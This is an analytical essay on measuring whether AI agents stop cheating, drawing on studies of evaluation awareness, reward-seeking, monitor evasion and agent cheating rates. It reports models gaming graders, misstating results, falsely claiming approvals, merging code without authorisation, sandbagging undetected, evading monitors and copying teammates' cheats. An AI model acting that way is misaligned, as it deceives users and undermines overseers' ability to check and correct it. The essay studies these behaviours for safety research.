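At a rate of 0.8%, an agent would cheat in about 8 of every 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's. The interval runs from less than 1 to 44. Most real tasks probably offer fewer chances to cheat than these scenarios, so the number in ordinary work could be lower. But there are only 25 scenarios, and running them more often would narrow the interval without showing how the model behaves in new ones.

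### One sentence about being tested

A low rate could mean that training gave the model a settled tendency to work honestly, or that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. To tell these apart, a tester can keep the task the same and change only whether the model believes it is being tested.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) tested two models on a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Half of the runs added a sentence to the start of the prompt describing the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the sentence, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53% of runs, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%.

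One sentence removed about four-fifths of Fable 5.2's cheating, whereas both of its rates should have been low if Anthropic had simply made it more averse to cheating. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post arguing that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested. Fable 5.2 seems to be the first exception.

The rate without the sentence may also flatter the model, because Fable 5.2 might have suspected a test in some of those runs anyway. Let a be the share of runs in which it did, and suppose that it then cheats 7% of the time, as it does when told. If it cheats at rate u in the other runs, then

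34 = 7a + u(1 − a), so u = (34 − 7a)/(1 − a)

If the model never suspected a test, u is 34%. If it suspected one in 43% of runs, u is about 54%, almost as high as the rate for Fable 5.1.

The 43% figure is real, but it comes from a different set of tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes it from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. It found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate,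 readers can't tell how much to discount the audit's good results.

The Fable 5.2 work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The test used one sentence, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work, and one honeypot on which the model was known to cheat. The post was originally titled "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice dropped that title, was no longer so sure it was true, and pointed readers to a comment by Tim Hua.

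The sentence may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted. A general warning against unintended solutions, which didn't mention observation, roughly halved cheating for most of the models that Roth and colleagues tested. A model told that a benchmark measures its behaviour might reasonably infer that how it solves the task matters. That would be closer to following instructions than to behaving well because it is being watched. A tester could check this by comparing a sentence that asks for honest work without mentioning a test with one that mentions a test but explicitly allows any route to the answer.

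Some of peralice's other results are harder to explain as a misread hint. On a set of honeypots still in development, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments and cheated about 10% of the time overall, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought that Anthropic might have solved simple reward hacking and that the grader's flags were false alarms. On looking more closely, peralice found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code by small but important amounts.

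Then peralice gave the model an ordinary programming task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 whose grader had known flaws. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader timed, and tuned its solution to the test data. peralice thinks Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is limited to exploits that are easy to recognise. One programming task is weak evidence for this view, but Gray Swan's equal scores for the two models are consistent with it.

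### Training a model to attend to its grader

A model may come to behave differently in tests because reinforcement learning teaches it to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

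Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without ever thinking about a grader. A reward-seeker wants the grader's approval, so it can behave well for as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out why this is hard to detect: whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that wants to do the task.

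The researchers therefore set the grader against somebody else. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Pick two ways of doing the same thing, such as a for-loop and a list comprehension, which are alternative ways to process a list in Python.
2. Train one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks implying that graders reward comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers loops.
3. Train another copy on documents implying the reverse.
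4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each writes comprehensions.

The difference between the two rates is the grader gap. For example, if the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. If the documents had merely made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would write more of them and the gap would stay near zero. Højmark and colleagues used training to change the models' beliefs because a model may distrust claims in a prompt.

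They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to rise as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. The training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

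The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had taught it that graders reward honesty or completed tasks. The documents affected the early version much less. The pattern was the same in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

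To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less for a second model, in which Redwood had found a weaker tendency to exploit rewards. These results are good evidence that the gap measures something real.

The o3 results don't show that the models people use today are reward-seekers. OpenAI took these versions from a run without safety training, and later training may reduce the tendency or hide it. If developers penalise cheating and the model learns only that graders penalise it, the model will behave well wherever it expects a grader, and possibly nowhere else. The results would look much like the 34% and 7% for Fable 5.2, although nobody has measured that model's grader gap.

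*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) gives one relevant anecdote, in which Fable 5.2 knew that a training task's published answer was wrong but suspected that it would still be graded as correct. The model reasoned, correctly, that training would penalize the honest answer relative to the published one. In such cases it sometimes gives the higher-scoring answer with an elaborate justification. N8 Programs considers the justification well-meaning, but a wrong answer is still of little use to the user.

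According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 study of reward-seeking models found the same spread from cheating to more serious misbehaviour that MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported. A repair that teaches a model to cheat only when it predicts it won't be graded could therefore leave that wider problem in place and make it harder to find.

### Fewer flags and less readable reasoning

OpenAI reports similar progress in its own tests and is fairly open about the limits of those tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers the predecessor of the model that came first in Gray Swan's ranking. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also respected security boundaries better and kept more closely to its authorised task.

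Six days after publication, OpenAI expanded the card's account of these limits. The card now states that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also clarified which tests it had built after training, since a model may do well on an older test only because its training covered something similar.

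GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform secretly in evaluations, the model could do so without detection. It also sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These tests were adversarial, so they show the model's capabilities rather than its tendencies.

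Still, they affect how strongly a fall in flags indicates better behaviour. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves seriously in 2% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of those cases, so 1.6% of tasks are flagged. If a later model misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40% of cases, the flags halve even though the behaviour hasn't changed. A drop in detection that large is unlikely to explain the whole fall here, because results on OpenAI's other tests also improved. But nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall is due to weaker detection.

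OpenAI also measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored, which it calls metagaming. The measure covers only metagaming that appears in the written reasoning, so if a model writes down less of what it is considering, the measured rate could fall while the behaviour continues.

### From tests to ordinary work

Studying real use avoids part of this problem, since people using a coding agent for work aren't testing it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by Transluce, an AI research organisation, of 8,600 coding sessions. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems.

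The study looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means giving a misleading account of success, as when an agent said it had converted a set of tests but had deleted one it couldn't get to work. Monitor evasion means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission. A language model judged each session against detailed written criteria and marked misconduct as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

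The judge found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Across both collections, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour, so the 2% in Transluce's summary applies only to the public sessions. The gap between the collections suggests that different users, tasks and models can change the rate by a factor of ten or more, so there is unlikely to be a single rate for "coding agents".

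The UK AI Security Institute reported higher cheating rates from its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones. The institute concludes that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal, which is mildly encouraging for attempts to repair the problem through training.

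It would be a mistake to set these figures beside Gray Swan's and conclude that cheating has fallen from 14% to 0.8%.

| Source | Setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 25 private scenarios | Cheating, averaged over scenarios | 0.8 to 62.8% |
| UK AISI | Hacking puzzles with explicit rules | Any attempt to break the rules or leave the task's scope | 7.8 to 14.1% |
| Zhang | Public coding sessions | Severe cases of one behaviour | 1.8% and 1.9% |
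| METR | Early version of the coding test MirrorCode | Attempts at reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.6 | About 80% |

The METR figure, which MIRI cites in its survey, shows how far a particular set of tasks can push the rate up. What an observer measures is roughly

o × c × d

where o is the share of tasks with an exploit within reach, c is the chance that the agent takes it, and d is the chance that the observer notices. A honeypot sets o to 1. In ordinary work o might be 5%, so a measured rate of 2% would mean that agents took at least 40% of the opportunities they had. If every session offered an opportunity, the same 2% would mean that agents nearly always resisted.

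The formula leaves out false alarms, which matter most when the behaviour is rare. If 1% of sessions contain severe misconduct and a judge wrongly flags 1% of the others, about half of its flags are wrong. Transluce worked particularly hard to avoid false alarms in severe cases. AISI also reduced false alarms, but treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor misses some cases.

The institute also counted failed attempts, which earn no reward. A rate also counts a web search the same as an attack. In one test that a faulty setup had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

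Public complaints can't be used to estimate how often models reward hack. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports, 217 of which a classifier labelled as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions went unreported.

### What the five tests of a repair would need

The first section set out five tests for a repair. The first is whether the repair stops the known exploit and still lets the agent do the task honestly. Fable 5.2 fails this test on peralice's honeypot, where it still cheated in a third of runs with no mention of a test. GPT-6.2 Astra does far better in Gray Swan's scenarios, but a cheating rate covers only half of the test, since an agent that gave up on every task would score 0%. Dreadnode had to set aside results from Grok 4.20 for much the same reason. A fuller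 score would also report honest completions, as Dreadnode did.

Evidence on close variants is weaker. Gray Swan runs variants of its scenarios, but an average across them can't show whether a model that resists one variant fails on another. peralice's programming task suggests that Fable 5.2 resists obvious exploits but still uses subtler ones.

The third test, behaviour in unfamiliar environments, has the best support. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, so a model that does well on them has probably learned more than a list of forbidden tricks. OpenAI's evaluations built after training serve the same purpose. An environment can also be unfamiliar because of the other agents in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how cheating spreads between agents.

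In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, those that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat.

When the shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

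A model that passes every test when working alone could therefore fail in a team, such as the group of OpenAI agents that shared a message board. Vaid doesn't establish whether the models with the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test would resist a bad example. Testers could find out with fairly little effort by putting a bad example in the shared record.

None of these studies ran the fourth test, which would take a model that rarely cheats and train it further on a reward it can exploit. A simple calculation shows why low rates are not enough. Suppose that an agent cheats in 0.8% of attempts, independently each time, and that a flawed grader scores cheating above honest work. If a company has the agent make n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a cheat is

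1 − 0.992ⁿ

This is about 12% for 16 attempts and about 55% for 100. Choosing the best of 100 attempts is mild pressure compared with a training run, and training would also make further cheating more likely each time it rewarded a cheat. The o3 results are consistent with this, since the model's attention to the grader grew with training, but those versions had no safety training to wear away.

The fifth test is whether the repair holds when the model believes that nobody is checking. The Fable 5.2 comparison is the most direct evidence on this, and it is unfavourable, but it covers only half of the question. Convincing a model that it isn't in a test is much harder than telling it that it is, because a suspicious model can discount anything in the prompt, as Mythos 5 did in the replays of the UK AISI incident. Tasks copied from real work, like those in OpenAI's coding simulation, may be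 the best material for convincing it.
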